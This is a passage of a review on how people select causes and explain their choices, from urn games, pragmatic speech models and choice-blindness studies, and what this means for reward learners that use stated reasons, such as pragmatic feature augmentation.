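The same ball stays ahead under each rule, but when either is enough the gap shrinks from 0.52 to 0.10.

Quillien and Lucas first compared the correlation measure with average ratings from nine earlier studies. Some participants had judged games of chance like Alice's. Others had rated how far a team member was responsible or to blame for the team's result, or how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 caused him to become president. The measure fitted all nine sets of ratings well. For the four sets on blame and responsibility, its errors were slightly smaller than those of a model other researchers had designed for such judgments.

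However, these data could not show which theory was right, because the necessity-sufficiency measure also fitted well, and so did the correlation measure with s set to 0. Most earlier studies had used only two causes, a case in which the theories make similar predictions.

### Four experiments with more causes

Quillien and Lucas designed games with at least three possible causes. In the first three experiments, participants played ten rounds and then saw the result of another player's round. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that this player had won because of each coloured ball.

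In the first game, coloured balls made up one tenth of the balls in two urns and nine tenths in two others, and a player needed three coloured balls to win. Participants judged a player who had drawn four coloured balls, so no single ball was necessary. In that case, the necessity-sufficiency measure is higher for the likely draws, while the correlation measure is higher for the unlikely ones. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average rating of 6.45 and the likely ones 5.35. People can therefore rate an unlikely cause higher even when the outcome did not depend on it.

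The second experiment used three urns in which 1, 10 and 19 of the 20 balls were coloured, and a player needed two coloured balls to win. When the player drew a coloured ball from all three urns, participants rated the draw from the middle urn highest as a cause of the win, at 6.52, against 5.52 for the first urn and 5.12 for the third. This rules out a simple preference for the rarest draw. In most imagined rounds, the player gets a black ball from the first urn and a coloured one from the third, so the middle urn decides the result.

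A second group saw a player draw a black ball from the third urn but win with the other two. They rated the unlikely draw 7.65 and the middle one 6.36. The rules and probabilities were the same as before, so the change must come from what actually happened. If people imagine rounds close to the actual one, the third urn often gives a black ball in those rounds, and the player then also needs the unlikely draw to win.

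The third experiment, with 545 participants, tested more sharply how the actual round affects ratings. A player needed an orange ball, which had a probability of 0.95, and at least one purple ball from two urns, where the probabilities of drawing purple were 0.90 and 0.05. When the player drew all three, participants rated the orange ball highest, at 7.44, against 6.17 for the likely purple ball and 4.11 for the unlikely one. When the player drew a black ball from the 0.90 urn instead, the rating of the unlikely purple ball rose to 7.57, above the orange ball's 6.95. Sampling from prior probabilities alone predicts the wrong highest-rated ball in both cases.

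In the fourth experiment, 357 people watched videos of a game like pinball. A top flipper sent a ball left or right, and a lower flipper on that side then sent it into a bucket or off the screen. Participants rated the extent to which the player won because of the top flipper's direction. The rating was 7.11 if the ball would have missed the bucket on the other side, and 4.95 if it would have gone in there too. An unusual direction for the top flipper raised the rating only in the first case, and only slightly, from 6.98 to 7.24. Ratings also depended slightly on the usual direction of the lower flipper the ball never reached.

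The next table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings. The first experiment had too few conditions for this comparison.

| Experiment | Correlation, s = 0.73 | Necessity-sufficiency | Correlation, prior probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Orange and purple balls | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Pinball | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The evidence that people imagine worlds close to the actual one is strong, because the version without this assumption did badly every time. The evidence for correlation over necessity and sufficiency is weaker. The figures for each of the two urn games come from only five average ratings. In the orange and purple game, the necessity-sufficiency measure predicted the averages better, although the two measures fitted individual ratings about equally well. Correlation did better on individual ratings in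 the other two games.

Individuals are harder to predict than averages. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, then asked to what extent one hormone was present or absent because of another. The correlation measure's predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the average ratings but at 0.73 with a typical student's own ratings. The best value of s ranged across students from about 0 to above 0.75, with a median of 0.26, so a reward learner that serves one person could not safely assume that s is 0.73.

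### From strengths to stated reasons

Rating every cause is not the same as giving a reason, because someone who gives a reason picks one cause and leaves out the rest. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, use a softmax to turn the score of each possible cause into the probability that a person picks it. With causal strength as the score, and in the notation of the earlier formulas, this is

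P(j) = exp(β·strength(j)) / the sum of exp(β·strength(k)) over every cause k

Reward learners use a formula of the same form, but with the feature's contribution in place of its causal strength. A learner could therefore switch to causal strength by changing only the score.

The noise parameter β would need to be chosen carefully, because the strengths are correlations and cannot exceed 1. When Alice needs both balls and people sample from prior probabilities, the strengths are 0.61 for the green ball and 0.25 for the other. People would name the green ball 59 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 86 per cent with β = 5. However, if the person always takes the better option, the strengths do not depend on the scale of the reward, which removes one problem with advantage-weighted selection.

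Droop and colleagues tested this approach on 284 people. Each participant explained 12 outcomes by picking one cause from a list. In one story, a contestant passes a cookery test by finishing a main course or a dessert in time, as long as the judge likes the dish. Participants saw which dishes the contestant had finished but had to infer which ones the judge had liked.

When both visible causes had occurred, participants tended to pick the less probable one, as the correlation measure predicts. The full model combined this measure with inference about the hidden causes, and its predictions correlated at 0.74 with the proportions of people who chose each cause. A simpler version ignored causal strength and scored each contributing cause only by the probability that it had occurred. Its predictions correlated at 0.78, and it fitted individual choices much better than the full model did.

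The full model's main mistake was favouring visible causes. Participants chose hidden ones, such as the judge liking the dessert, 61 per cent of the time. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to name what the listener would otherwise have to work out. The model also made many wrong predictions about failures, such as a contestant not passing the test. These results count against using causal strength as the only score, even though rarity influenced what people picked.

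### Close and lopsided choices

A learner could apply these measures to the two flats by treating each advantage of flat A as a coloured ball and the choice of A as the win. If the tenant always takes the better flat, the choice is close. A leads by only 0.5, so it needs all three advantages, just as Alice needed both balls. Without B's advantage in size, the choice would be lopsided, with A leading by 4.5, and any one of A's advantages would be enough.

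Suppose again that 15 in 20 flats are as cheap as A and 1 in 20 has a balcony, and that 8 in 20 have as short a commute. If the tenant imagines flats in these proportions and keeps flat B the same, the causal strengths are:

| Advantage | Contribution | Share of flats that have it | Close: necessity-sufficiency | Close: correlation | Lopsided: necessity-sufficiency | Lopsided: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
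| Rent | 2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Commute | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Balcony | 1 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Both measures put the rare balcony first in the close choice and the common low rent first in the lopsided one.

If the tenant imagines flats close to the actual one, with s = 0.73, the order stays the same but the prediction for the lopsided choice becomes weaker. In the close choice, the correlation scores are 0.32 for rent, 0.52 for commute and 0.69 for balcony. In the lopsided one, they are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.09. The noise level that Droop and colleagues fitted for their full model corresponds to a β of about 3.3. With that value as an illustration, the tenant would name the balcony 3.5 times as often as the rent in the close choice, and the rent 1.4 times as often as the balcony in the lopsided one.

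This step from games to flats is an inference, not an experimental result, because none of the participants explained a choice of their own.

The prediction for the close choice also depends on assuming that the tenant always takes the better flat. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the tenant takes flat A 62 per cent of the time when it has all three advantages and 38 per cent of the time without the balcony. If we replace the yes-or-no equation with these probabilities, and the tenant imagines flats in proportion to how common they are, the correlation scores become 0.21 for rent, 0.27 for the commute and 0.09 for the balcony. The balcony, which is rare, now scores lowest even in the close choice, because the tenant would often take a flat without one.

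If a tenant does choose consistently, their stated reason would be evidence of something different from what current learners assume. The size of an advantage's contribution would matter only by determining which combinations of advantages are enough to win. If the saving on rent contributed 2.4 instead of 2, flat A would still need all three advantages to win, so every score for the close choice would stay the same. The answer "the balcony" would be evidence that the balcony tipped the choice, but not that it contributed more than the saving on rent.

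## Naming what the listener does not yet know

The formulas for causal strength treat an explanation as one person's judgement about causes, so they don't account for the listener. The tenant may leave out whatever the listener already knows. A relative who has seen the adverts, for example, knows that flat A is cheap but may not know that the tenant wanted a balcony. The tenant might then mention the balcony even if it contributed less to the choice than the rent did. Droop and colleagues suspected something like this when their participants often named hidden causes instead of visible ones.

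### Explanation as conversation

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people follow certain maxims. They try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The psychologist Denis Hilton applied these maxims to explanations in 1990. In his conversational model, a cause can be real and necessary and still make a poor explanation. The United States would not have dropped an atom bomb on Japan if the two countries had been at peace, but someone who asks why it dropped the bomb learns nothing from hearing that they were at war.

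In two experiments, Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993, *Attribution in conversational context*) found that speakers named the necessary condition that the questioner did not know about. In the second experiment, speakers also explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the questioner knew. People who closely monitor how they come across to others were no more likely to adapt their explanations than anyone else, and if anything were less likely.

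If people explain their choices in the same way, how likely a tenant is to name the rent, the commute or the balcony depends on the listener, even if the weight the tenant gives each one stays fixed.

### The rational speech act model

In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed Grice's ideas mathematically in the rational speech act model, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adapted the model to answers to "why" questions.

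The model starts with a literal listener, who takes a message m at face value. This listener rules out every possible world in which m is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others:

L₀(world | m) ∝ P(world) × (1 if m is true in that world, otherwise 0)

The speaker knows the actual world and thinks about what this listener will do after hearing m. The usefulness of m is the reward that the listener can then expect:

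U(m, world) = the sum of P(a | m) × reward(a, world) over every action a

The speaker prefers useful messages that take little effort to produce and understand:

S(m | world) ∝ exp(β × (U(m, world) − cost(m)))

Finally, a pragmatic listener asks in which worlds the speaker would have chosen this message over the others:

L(world | m) ∝ P(world) × S(m | world)

A reward learner uses Bayes' rule in the same way when it updates on a stated reason. The possible worlds are the possible weights, and S is the selection model.

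Harding and colleagues give an example in which Bob arrives late to meet two friends, and one of them, Charlie, is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is a cause, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Charlie is also cross because Bob forgot Charlie's birthday. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks the other friend, who has time to give only one reason. Bob should apologise for both things if the birthday mattered, but would rather not bring it up if it did not. The right apology is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1.

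"Because you were late" is true either way, so a literal listener stays at 50 per cent and can expect a reward of 0. "Because you forgot the birthday" makes the literal listener apologise for both things, which is worth 1 if the birthday mattered and −1 if it did not. With β = 1 and no costs, the friend's choices are:

| What the friend says | Chance if only the lateness mattered | Chance if both mattered |
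|---|---|---|
| "You were late" | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| "You forgot the birthday" | 0.27 | 0.73 |

If the friend says "you were late", the pragmatic listener assigns a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73 to the birthday not having mattered. This assumes a β of 1, at which the friend often says unhelpful or even false things. With a β of 3, the probability rises to 0.95. Bob learns something from hearing a cause he already knew, because the friend would probably have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered.

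### What "because" means

Harding and colleagues give "because" a simple meaning, on which "E because C" is true whenever C is one of the actual causes of E, however minor or ordinary. In their account, the conversation determines which true answer is best.

Even with this simple meaning, a listener can learn more from an explanation than it states. Suppose Bob asks a friend why she is tanned, and she says "I was just in Rome". Bob can infer that it was sunny there, because otherwise the trip could not have caused the tan. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the explanation fails.

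A good answer also depends on what the listener has to decide. In another example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and both the thatch and the drought were necessary for the fire. Bob does not know which of them can cause fires, and he is thinking of replacing his own thatched roof. Either answer rules out one of the four causal structures he considers possible, so the two are equally informative, but naming the thatch is more useful to him. With the rewards that Harding and colleagues assign and a β of 1 for Bob's decision, he replaces the roof 73 per cent of the time after hearing about the thatch and 58 per cent after hearing about the drought.

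Often the speaker does not know what the listener will use the answer for. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to control the outcome. They represent this as a game in which the listener picks one factor and scores a point in each situation where changing that factor would change the outcome.

In Alice's game with the coloured balls, she drew a green ball, which had a probability of 0.1, and a blue ball, which had a probability of 0.4. If a listener knows these probabilities but not the rules, and thinks it equally likely that a player needs only the green ball, only the blue ball, both, or at least one of them, the listener will pick whichever ball the speaker names as the cause in the control game. If the player needs both, changing the green ball changes the result in 40 per cent of rounds and changing the blue ball in 10 per cent, so a helpful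 speaker names the green ball. If either is enough, the figures are 60 per cent for green and 90 per cent for blue, so the speaker names the blue ball. With β = 5, the speaker names the more helpful ball 82 per cent of the time under either rule.

The speaker therefore prefers the rare cause when both are necessary and the common one when either is enough, although rarity is not part of the meaning of "because" or the speaker's goal. This is an advantage over theories that assume a preference for abnormal causes. But the derivation covers only how often things happen. To explain why people blame the professor who takes a pen against the rules, Harding and colleagues would need a further assumption, for example that people treat forbidden acts as if they were rare.

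Harding and colleagues present no new experiment, but Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) tested a model of this kind in *Do as I explain*, varying the listener's goals and available actions across 12 conditions. The model accurately predicted that people would choose explanations that pointed the listener to the best action.

The wording of a reason also affects what a listener infers. In one of Harding and colleagues' cases, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is scarlet" is true, but a pragmatic listener will wrongly conclude that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target. Similarly, if a tenant says "it has a balcony" and not "it has outdoor space", a learner has some reason to think that a garden would not have done as well.

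### Surprise and the cost of stating the obvious

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, start from the reason people ask "why". In their model, people usually ask because something surprised them, which suggests that they believe something false or are missing a fact. The explainer works out what the questioner probably believes, then corrects it so that the event becomes less surprising. The value of an explanation u is

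V(u) = p(this event | corrected beliefs) + γ·p(next event | corrected beliefs) + γ²·p(the one after | corrected beliefs) + …

averaged over the beliefs that the questioner might have. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the explainer cares about preventing confusion later on. The explainer subtracts two costs from this value. One grows with the length of the explanation. The other is a social cost for every statement the listener already knows, since telling people what they know can embarrass or annoy them.

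The researchers tested this on 100 people, five of whom they later excluded. In each scenario, Alice takes Bob to a convenience store by a route that may seem odd, and Bob asks why they are going that way. Main Street may be closed, Alice may need cash, one of the two stores may be shut, and the bank's workers may be on strike. Participants ticked the facts they thought Alice should mention. The researchers compared each model's predictions with how often participants ticked each fact across 15 scenarios.

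| Version of the model | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes that Bob knows of nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but one more level of reasoning about the listener | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

The social cost made the largest difference. Without it, the model often added true but unnecessary facts, such as that Main Street was open. People almost never did this. Harding and colleagues treat repeating a known fact as merely useless, unless the speaker's choice of it conveys something else, as in the birthday example. Chandra and colleagues' results suggest that people actively avoid such repetition. A tenant may therefore leave out an obvious reason even with plenty of time to give it.

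People also mentioned facts that the listener would need later. When Alice needed cash and the bank was closed, many participants added that Main Street was closed too, because Bob would otherwise be surprised on the way back. For the same reason, a tenant might mention something that barely affected the present choice but would affect the next one.

The participants explained someone else's route from a list of four facts, so the study does not show how people explain their own tastes. Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that people ask "why" about things that do not surprise them, such as a preference for chocolate over vanilla. Similarly, no surprise prompts the question when a reward learner asks for a reason after every comparison, so the tenant has to guess what information would be useful.

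### What people learn from a reason

If speakers choose reasons in a regular way, listeners can infer the situation from the reason. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation* (2022), give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. She is good at one subject and bad at the other. When she says "I got in because I passed anatomy", most listeners will guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

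They tested such inferences with animations of billiard balls and of two employees who set off a motion detector. In the billiard scenes, one ball had an 80 per cent chance of getting past a blocker and the other had a 20 per cent chance. In the office scenes, the boss had told one employee to come in and the other to stay away. Participants first chose an explanation themselves, then read one by a fictional participant called Ben and judged which of two scenes Ben had seen.

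In the first experiment, 154 participants knew whether the outcome needed both causes or only one, but not which cause was abnormal. They judged which cause Ben had named on a scale from 0 (certainly the normal one) to 100 (certainly the abnormal one). The average was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when one was enough. In their own choices, 89 per cent of participants had named the abnormal cause when both were necessary, compared with 32 per cent when one was enough.

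This result is also a problem for the simplest version of the control game. In that version, people should prefer the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary exactly as strongly as they prefer the normal cause when one is enough, but the figures were 89 and 68 per cent respectively.

In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome had needed both. On a scale where 100 meant that it certainly had, they averaged 74 after Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 after he named the normal one. Bayes' rule gives a standard for comparison. Participants themselves named the abnormal cause 87 per cent of the time when both were necessary and 33 per cent when one was enough. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the probability that both were necessary, once Ben has named the abnormal cause, is

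0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

which is very close to the average answer. After Ben names the normal cause, the same rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16, so people were less confident than they should have been. (Kirfel and colleagues print 0.275 for this case, but that is the probability that one cause was enough after Ben names the abnormal one.)

How people explained things affected what they inferred. In the second experiment, 80 participants switched from the abnormal to the normal cause when one cause was enough, while 44 named the abnormal cause both times. Ben's choice of cause moved the first group's answers by 59 points and the second group's by 31. People seem to interpret a reason partly by considering what they would have said. A reward learner has no habits of explanation of its own, so it needs data on how different people explain their choices.

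Experiments with games of chance support the same conclusion. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), people tried to work out the rule behind the results of random draws from urns. Those who were told which draw someone had picked out as the cause got significantly closer to the rule than those who only saw the results or received other kinds of causal explanation.

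In *Show and tell* (2023), Nam, Hughes and colleagues measured how much explanations add to observations. The 156 participants tried to work out how the parts of three-part devices were connected. A part could light up by itself or because another part had activated it. One group saw which parts lit up, another read explanations such as "B activated because A activated", and a third got both. A robot supplied the explanations, which were always true but not always the most helpful. Guessing at random would get 33 per cent of the connections right.

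| Evidence | Connections right after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Observations | 43.6% |
| Explanations | 70.6% |
| Both | 66.7% |

Ten observations alone did not improve people's answers, while ten explanations improved them greatly. Adding observations to explanations did not help people, although it did help a program that used Bayes' rule. For 48 of the 53 people who got both, a model that ignored the observations predicted their answers better than one that used them. Participants may have relied on the explanations because they knew these were always true. An explanation also states which part set off the other, which a picture of two lit parts does not show.

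A reward learner has choices instead of observations, and stated reasons instead of explanations. The study suggests that reasons can be very useful, and that a program can gain by combining them with choices even where people do not. But the study's robot picked its explanations without trying to help. A tenant who picks reasons to suit a listener conveys extra information, which a learner can use only if it knows who the tenant thinks is listening.

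### Pragmatic feature preferences

Peng and colleagues built a reward learner on the idea that people teach when they explain. They reason that a person who says a mushroom is better because of its colour and shape is also implying that its weight does not matter. Their method has two parts, feature preferences and pragmatic augmentation.

The feature preferences come from extra questions. Besides asking which of two mushrooms the person prefers, the system asks whose size they prefer, whose colour, and so on. It trains the reward with two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce:

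comparison loss = −the sum of log P(chosen option over rejected option)

feature loss = −the sum of log P(preferred value over the other value), taken over the features

If the learned reward gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.9, that choice adds 0.11 to the comparison loss. If it gives the choice a probability of 0.1, the choice adds 2.30. The feature loss works in the same way, with the Bradley-Terry model applied to one feature at a time. The system minimises a weighted sum:

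total loss = (1 − λ) × comparison loss + λ × feature loss

Peng and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 consistently worked best. Asking which option is better on a given feature can reveal drawbacks of the chosen option that a stated reason would leave out. A tenant who says they chose flat A for its rent will still say, if asked, that flat B is better on size.

The augmentation treats every feature the person did not mention as irrelevant and swaps the two options' values on it. Suppose a person prefers a mushroom with values (0, 1) to one with values (10, 2) and says the first feature was the important one. The system adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). With three unmentioned features, there are seven ways to swap one or more of them, so one answer produces seven extra comparisons.

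Peng and colleagues consider two reasons a person might not mention a feature. The feature might be irrelevant in general, in which case the system could give it any value, or irrelevant only in this context, in which case the system should use only the values that the person saw. They assume the second because it is more cautious.

### Mushrooms, flights and people

In the mushroom task, each mushroom had six features with three possible values each, and the true reward depended on one, three or all six features. Peng and colleagues compared learning from comparisons alone, with either addition, and with both. Learning with both additions reached an accurate reward with the fewest comparisons. Learning with only one did slightly worse, and comparisons alone did worst. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, because the system could then swap more features.

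The simulated user in this experiment always named every feature that affected the reward. That made the rule about unmentioned features true by construction, so the experiment shows how much the rule helps when it holds.

The flight task used descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study. The features were the arrival time, the price, the number of stops, the longest stop and four airlines. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again needed fewer comparisons than learning from comparisons alone. People in the earlier study were describing a reward function that the researchers had given them, and descriptions like the one quoted sum up a whole set of preferences. Someone explaining a single choice may mention much less.

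Peng and colleagues also ran the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each of three kinds of question. Each person answered 30 questions, and the answers confirmed the simulated results. People who answered questions about every feature took longer, were more frustrated and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who gave only comparisons. People who gave comparisons and also described what mattered showed no significant increase in any of these. However, with 12 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

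These participants did not have to work out what they wanted either. The researchers gave them a written reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. Anyone with that page in front of them can read off every feature that counts. The study therefore supports the method for people who give complete lists, but it does not test whether people do so when they explain their own choices.

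### Swapping the features of the two flats

The tenant who chose flat A shows what happens when the list is incomplete. A's advantages in rent, commute and balcony contribute 2, 1.5 and 1, and its smaller size contributes −4, so A leads by 0.5. The tenant says "the rent". The system then treats commute, balcony and size as irrelevant and adds seven comparisons in which one or more of them are swapped between the flats, all labelled "A is better". But swapping a feature reverses the sign of its contribution, so swapping only the commutes changes that contribution from 1.5 to −1.5 and lowers A's margin by 3.

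| Values swapped | A's margin | Chance that the tenant would pick A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 62% |
| Commute | −2.5 | 8% |
| Balcony | −1.5 | 18% |
| Commute and balcony | −4.5 | 1% |
| Size | 8.5 | over 99% |
| Commute and size | 5.5 | over 99% |
| Balcony and size | 6.5 | over 99% |
| All three | 3.5 | 97% |

Three of the seven new labels are false. The cautious reading does not prevent this, because the swaps use only values that the tenant saw. The four true labels do not correct the error. Across the eight comparisons, the commute, the balcony and the size each favour the winning flat half the time, in every combination, so a learner fits these comparisons best by giving all three a weight of 0. ReCouPLe's equality variant makes a weaker assumption, that the unnamed features cancel out.

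"The rent" is a true and sensible answer when the tenant is asked "Why did you take A?". Peng and colleagues instead ask which features were important for the decision, which invites a longer answer. If the tenant replied "the rent, the commute, the balcony and the size", the system would have no relevant features left to swap and would add no false labels. The rule therefore depends on people hearing the question as a request for a full list.

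### Two meanings of silence

Even a cooperative speaker who wants to teach the listener may leave out something important. Harding and colleagues describe a man whose milk keeps disappearing. His flatmate Dana often takes it, and his flatmate Charlie rarely does. Suppose Dana takes some on 90 per cent of days and Charlie on 10 per cent, independently. One day both have taken some, and a third flatmate explains the missing milk by saying "Charlie took some". Before hearing this, the man thought it 99 per cent likely that Dana had taken some, given that milk was missing. If he takes the answer literally, that probability falls to 90 per cent. The speaker can safely omit Dana because the listener already suspects her.

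When Bob asked why Charlie was cross, his friend's silence about the birthday meant something else. Bob did not know whether the birthday mattered, and his friend would have told him if it had, so the silence was evidence that it had not. Silence about a feature can mean that the feature does not matter or that the listener already knows it does, but Peng and colleagues' rule allows only for the first possibility.

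Silence is therefore most misleading about the things nearly everyone wants. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers may take for granted that accuracy matters and write only about tone. If the learner then treats accuracy as irrelevant, it will create comparisons in which a false answer wins because it is friendlier.

A learner can include both possibilities by adding the listener's knowledge to the selection model. Let k stand for what the person believes the listener knows. The probability of a reason is then an average over k:

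s(j | w, A, B) = the sum of P(k) × s(j | w, A, B, k) over every k

Suppose the learner starts with a 50 per cent probability that the commute mattered to the tenant. If it mattered, the tenant would mention it 60 per cent of the time to a listener who seemed not to know about it, and 5 per cent of the time to one who seemed to know. If it did not matter, the tenant would never mention it. The table shows how the learner should update that probability when the tenant does not mention the commute.

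| What the learner assumes about silence | Probability that the commute mattered |
|---|---|
| Unmentioned features are irrelevant | 0 |
| The tenant thinks that the listener does not know | 0.29 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.40 |
| The tenant thinks that the listener knows | 0.49 |

The cause a tenant names depends on what they believe the listener knows, and that belief may be wrong. A tenant who told the letting agent about a long commute may assume that the agent's website has a record of it. Someone typing into a blank box may assume that the program has no information, or that it has access to everything on the screen.

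The tenant's belief about what the listener knows also changes during the conversation. Suppose the tenant has cited the rent to explain three choices in a row. If people avoid repeating what the listener knows, the tenant may cite the commute for the fourth, even though the rent contributed just as much as before. Under the signed rule, the learner would treat this answer as evidence that the commute now contributed more. To avoid this mistake, it would have to keep track of what the tenant has already told it.

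## Whether people know why they chose

In their simple form, the selection models so far assume that the tenant knows why they chose flat A. But suppose the tenant tends to prefer whichever flat they viewed last and doesn't realise it. If they viewed A last, they may sincerely say they chose it for the rent.

### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference when the interviewer suggested it.

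Mistakes alone would not show that people lack access to the causes of their choices, since they might have some access but use it badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore add the premise that if people consult a memory of how they decided, they should describe the influences on them better than someone who was not there. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and rated how much each of the five facts had influenced each judgment.

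The researchers compared readers who saw different versions to calculate how much each fact had actually influenced the average judgment. They also asked observers who had not read the application to guess how such facts would affect their judgments, for example how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

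| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and real influence | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers guessed it just as well (0.98). Both groups were wrong about what had influenced the other three judgments, and in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on shared theories about what usually causes what. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party may work out why people enjoy parties, check that their worst enemies were not there, and answer that they liked the people. On this view, people give the right answer when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but a right answer is not evidence that they found it by introspection.

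If this is correct, the probability that a person gives a particular reason depends on how plausible the reason sounds and hardly at all on the person's weights. A learner could then infer very little about those weights from the reason.

### Gaps in the argument

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

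They also accepted that people may have named a real cause and missed another. In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, such cues raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected word would have given it without the cue, and for some of the others the cue may have worked only because their mother used Tide.

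The correlations in the counsellor experiment compare averages for five facts, so they cannot show whether a reader who was unusually put off by the spilled coffee also said so. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the original statistical tests were unsuitable and that readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

The debate then stalled. The psychologist Peter White concluded that nobody could test the original claim, as Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. One of his reasons was that accuracy is a poor measure of introspection, because people can infer a correct answer and introspection can be mistaken.

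### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to examine individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

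People noticed the swap immediately in 13 per cent of 354 trials. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. Even when the faces were dissimilar and people had as much time as they liked, they immediately noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

Some participants defended the swapped photograph with features that only it had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman, for example, might say they chose the woman in the swapped photograph for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many could have applied to either face. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found no difference between explanations of swapped and ordinary choices in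 emotion, detail or confidence. In 2006, Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of 163 explanations of swapped choices with that of 228 ordinary ones and found very few differences.

This similarity raises the possibility that people also make up their ordinary explanations, but it does not prove that they do. Someone who likes big eyes may have chosen many faces for that reason and may also find big eyes in the photograph they rejected.

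The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, asked 180 supermarket customers to choose between two jams and between two teas, then used double-ended jars to swap one of the choices. Customers noticed about a third of the swaps, even counting anyone who said that the taste or smell had somehow changed. They noticed no more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Yet Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, report that when people heard a description of the experiment with faces, the vast majority were confident that they would have noticed.

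### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

The detection rates depend on people speaking up, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested whether they do. On a computer, 41 people each made 30 choices between photographs, and the program swapped 8 of the chosen photographs. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which ones the program had swapped. Participants correctly picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked only 3 per cent of the other pairs. Their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, had widened at the swapped photographs whether or not they objected.

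Participants who had kept quiet about the swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen.

A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces, which made it closer to the original. These participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither mentioned nor later identified, but this could also be a sign of mental effort. People may therefore really miss many swaps when the faces are unfamiliar. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reviews studies in which people noticed many more swaps, including one where children noticed about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar chocolate brands.

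Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found across three experiments that people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But politeness cannot fully explain why people accept swaps. In the online experiment described in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people still accepted options they had not chosen, even after the researchers told them to look for false results.

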